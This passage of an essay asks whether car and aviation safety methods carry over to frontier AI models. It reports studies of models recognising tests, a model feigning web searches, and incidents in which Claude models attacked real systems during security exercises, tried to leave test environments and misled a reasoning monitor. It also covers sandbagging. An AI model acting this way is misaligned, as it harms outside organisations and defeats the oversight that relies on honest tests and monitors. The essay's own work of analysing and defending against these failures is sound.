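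Readers also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable if acceleration is itself the danger, but the redactions prevent the public from checking how close the company was to the threshold.

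In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

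## Whether the substitutes work for frontier models

Developers of frontier models can use all the methods that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers use in place of a complete list of failures. They can bound harm by testing, track how often something new turns up, design against severe effects whatever the cause, and correct problems after release. Each method depends on conditions that a general-purpose model meets only partly. These conditions become harder to meet as use expands from one job inside one company to any purpose by anyone.

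### Tests that resemble real use

A limit on the rate of harm holds only for conditions like those of the test. Carmakers can try to drive the same roads as their customers. Nobody can plan such a route for a chatbot, but a developer with millions of users has a record of what they asked the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI uses this record:

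1. Researchers sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies.
4. A grading model counts each known kind, and the resulting rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

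The sample includes odd requests that no tester would have thought of, so it can reveal unlisted causes of misbehaviour much as ordinary driving can.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which OpenAI fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

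The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, so even a tenfold safety margin would have been too small. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5.

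Rare behaviour is a harder problem. If a million simulated conversations produced no catastrophe, the zero-event formula would show only that the rate is below about one in 330,000. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in such a test.

Unlike hazards such as snow and low sun, some users also deliberately look for weaknesses. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards. If the user posts it online and thousands of people copy it, the rate measured before release no longer applies, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer can keep sampling conversations and update its classifiers, but this corrects failures after release rather than establishing a limit on them beforehand.

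The model itself soon changes too. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Heavy use partly makes up for the short time each version is in use. A model that handles a billion requests a day handles about 70 billion in ten weeks, and if none of them caused a particular harm, the rate of that harm would be below one in 23 billion. No carmaker can collect evidence that fast. But evidence from use arrives after release and covers only harm that somebody notices.

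### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk from behaviour that never occurs during testing. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer in testing might still get a dangerous one once in a million attempts. The paper calls the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. Like a near miss, it measures how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even if every recorded answer was harmless.

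To make a forecast, they estimate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, suggests these points should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

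If the line is straight, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It shrinks by a third in this invented example:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one causes a failure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
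| 100,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but a million user prompts would probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

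The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the tests, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mix, and that users do not adapt to the model. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance of one fixed sentence of instructions, because sampling thousands of full answers to each prompt takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, by steering the model to produce such answers more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another source of inputs for the forecast, and warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

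A later test on real prompts was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts from a public collection of chats marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 2,050, and their forecast was about 60 times too low.

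They explain that the forecast needs a tail that stays straight and a test set that includes every kind of prompt that matters. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that users send, the line describes only the other kinds, so unlisted causes can spoil the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simple simulated maze, this training cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But it makes a model more predictable only for the risk that its developers score.

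The same is true of the forecast. It can cover unlisted prompts that lead to a listed harm, just as a count of false braking includes incidents with unlisted triggers, but it cannot cover a harm that nobody has named.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car on a test track, a frontier model may behave differently when it is being measured, and it can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to explain most of its answers.

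As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 when it treats the task as real, and one in 100,000 when it treats it as a likely test. If it treats 99% of tests and 5% of real tasks as likely tests, it misbehaves about once in 50,000 tests and once in 1,050 real tasks. The tests then understate the risk by a factor of about 48. Running more tests would estimate the rate of misbehavior in tests more precisely, but it would not correct this understatement.

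Recent models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes figures from the *system card* for Mythos 5.2, the report that Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic judged this partly from the model's internal activity, so the figures include suspicions that the model never wrote down.

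As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these suspicions changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers cannot correct the test results for it. Anthropic was more cautious in October 2025 with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had recognised the tests so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

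Simulated deployment is the best response so far to the problem of test awareness. Because the prompts come from real users, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. OpenAI has also tried this with 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using another model to imitate the responses of software tools. When a grading model compared two versions of the same session, it at first mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

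Realistic tests can miss dangerous behavior, though, because ordinary conversations contain few opportunities to cause a catastrophe. A model that behaves well in them may have had no chance to do otherwise. Testers can create such opportunities, but this makes the situation look more like a test.

### New abilities and new kinds of failure

A falling rate of surprises is reassuring only if the system and its uses stay much the same. New tools and abilities keep adding ways for a model to fail. Calculator hacking, for instance, is possible only if the model has a browser.

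OpenAI's audits provide some evidence that developers can keep up with new kinds of misaligned behaviour. Across the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind in ChatGPT that they knew of, and their audit would have found it before release. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would find rare behaviour. The GPT-5.4 audit was meant to detect anything that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations, so it could miss a behaviour that occurs almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

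A search can also run out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with expectations, relying partly on trends from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. Anthropic's August risk report lists possible sudden changes in abilities and tendencies among the limitations of its argument.

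A developer can still estimate the discovery rate for one version with a fixed set of tools, and start a new count whenever the version or the tools change. But with a new version every ten to twelve weeks, the developer has little time to collect rare events before the count starts again.

### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Each model was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and was told that it had no internet access. A setup mistake at an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

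Anthropic had not foreseen this combination. It had never tested a security exercise in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to the real world, and which had no solution within the permitted area. Before release, Anthropic's system card had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic recreated similar situations in simulation and found large differences:

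| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in other computing tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

The incidents were hard to find, even though Anthropic had the records. In July, Anthropic reported three of them after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The three involved only six runs, or one in 23,500, and four of the six attacked the same target in the same exercise. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed some runs with internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using an automatic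 filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a hazard log had recorded the model's explanation as the cause, engineers would have fixed the network connection and left the model unchanged.

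Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had reported milder forms of both before, and does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. A count of new failure types might therefore have stayed flat while the consequences became much worse.

In the replications, whenever Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true. Models that suspect a test may therefore behave worse as well as better, so a developer cannot assume that its tests always err in the same direction.

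Anthropic has since added these scenarios to its pre-release tests and set stricter requirements for outside testing companies. New monitors stop a run if the model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic has also expanded training on impossible tasks, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of this training out of Mythos 5. It did so partly because staff found the resulting model easier to work with. Its tests at the time showed only a small decline in behaviour, within the normal variation between training runs.

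The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident involving models it had deliberately given internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. AISI resumed most of these tests about two months after reporting the incident.

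### Severe outcomes and independent fallbacks

A short list of catastrophes can partly substitute for aviation's failure conditions. But most severe effects of an aircraft failure are limited to the airplane and the people in or near it, while a model's effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. The list might cover most routes to sudden mass death, but it will probably miss slower harm that builds up over many small decisions.

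Nobody can assign these outcomes a credible probability per request either. Aviation's single-failure rule is easier to apply. The developer assumes the model will do the worst thing it can, and shows that a separate safeguard would prevent the catastrophe. That safeguard has to keep working when the model fails, and must not share the model's weaknesses.

| Possible fallback | How it might fail together with the model |
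| --- | --- |
| Another model that reads the first one's reasoning | The same false reasoning may convince both |
| A classifier that examines requests and actions | It may miss an unfamiliar attack, or someone may switch it off |
| No internet connection, or no permission to make dangerous changes | Someone may configure it wrongly |
| Checks outside the developer's control, such as companies screening orders for synthetic DNA | They do not depend on the model, but a user may find a supplier that does no checks |

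Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on three of the incidents. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The classifier that supervises Claude when it codes without constant approval would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident involving an unreleased research model. The cyberattack classifiers did best, flagging more than 40% of the steps in every incident, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

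Monitoring may become a weaker fallback as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

In the four incidents, the mistake that opened the internet connection weakened both the network barrier and the model's own restraint. The models had been told they were offline, and this false instruction probably made it easier for them to treat real systems as simulated. Cutting off the internet looks like the most independent barrier because it works whatever the model is trying to do, but under the FAA's definition, engineers would have to count the loss of both protections as a single failure.

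Suppose the network barrier fails in one run in 1,000, and the model attacks something outside its task equally often. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in a million runs. But if a model with an unexpected connection attacks a real system half the time, harm occurs once in 2,000 runs, or 500 times as often. The model's tendency to attack systems outside its task resembles a latent failure in an aircraft, because it had no outside effect while the network barrier held.

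### Learning from incidents after release

A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million requests happens 100 times a day in a model that handles a billion requests a day. If the developer takes 30 days to fix it, it happens 3,000 times.

Such volumes also make problems easier to find. Even if monitoring caught only one event in 100, it would catch about one a day. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then add a classifier or withdraw a feature for every user at once, much faster than airlines can modify their airplanes. Whether this is good enough depends on the harm:

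| Harm | Would incidents reveal it? | Could the developer correct it in time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model pretends to have searched the web | Yes, in the records of its work | Yes, since each case does little damage |
| The model gives dangerous medical advice | Sometimes, because many users never report the result | For later users, but not for those already injured |
| The model helps someone make a weapon that could kill thousands | Possibly only after an attack | No |
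| A model's weights reach people who intend to misuse them | Possibly | No, because nobody can recall every copy |
| The model quietly does poor work on safety research | Probably not | Only if someone checks the work independently |

The first two rows suit a process like the one for driverless cars, though the second requires the developer to look for injuries that users do not report. For the last three rows, the developer needs strong evidence before release. Anthropic's August risk report makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments for reversible threats, irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse work across many tasks.

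The forecasting method could give early warning of some irreversible harms. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and using it to predict how much longer a model can operate at low risk. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million would give the developer a reason to act before any user received a dangerous answer. The method works only for behaviours that someone has chosen to measure, as is also true of leading indicators for cars.

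### Restricted uses and open release

Barrett and colleagues' fictional company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work near people. It has a much easier problem than the developer of a public chatbot because it knows what the agent will work on and who will use it. It can also test the agent on past tasks, which the agent would struggle to tell from real work. About 3,000 independent, representative tasks without a dangerous mistake would support the claim that the agent makes at most one such mistake per 1,000 tasks.

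| Condition | Coding agent in one company | Model open to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known conditions of use | One body of code and a fixed set of tools | Almost anything a user asks |
| Users who are not looking for failures | Mostly, though a dishonest employee could be an exception | No |
| A system that stays the same | Yes, while the supplier offers that version | A new version every few months |
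| An independent fallback | Review, limited permissions, and limits on the robots' speed and force | Classifiers and monitoring, but little control over what people do with the answers |
| Correction before severe harm | Stop the agent and recall the robots | Depends on the harm |

A mechanical limit on a robot's speed is similar to the fallbacks used in aviation, because it works whatever is wrong with the code. But in their safety case, Barrett and colleagues raise the concern that bad code may be in products before anyone detects the problem.

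The dispute over older methods is partly about what kind of problem frontier models present. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into questions without a scientific consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and accepted practices that organisations fail to carry out. On this division, correcting for test awareness is an unsolved scientific question. Releasing a model without defining its intended use conflicts with established practice, and neglecting to list foreseeable misuse is at least partly a failure to do accepted work. Ziosi and colleagues think that frontier AI brings qualitatively new challenges, while Feakins and colleagues maintain that the lessons of safety engineering still apply. The robot company's use fits the second view better, because a safety case needs a stated use and environment and the company can describe both.

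Developers can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Checking customers should reduce deliberate misuse, but it does little to stop a model from behaving recklessly for an honest customer.

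Any restriction also has to hold in practice. The security exercises that went wrong were a restricted use, with set tasks, no public users and supposedly no internet access. Trying to reach an outside address before each run could have revealed the open connection.
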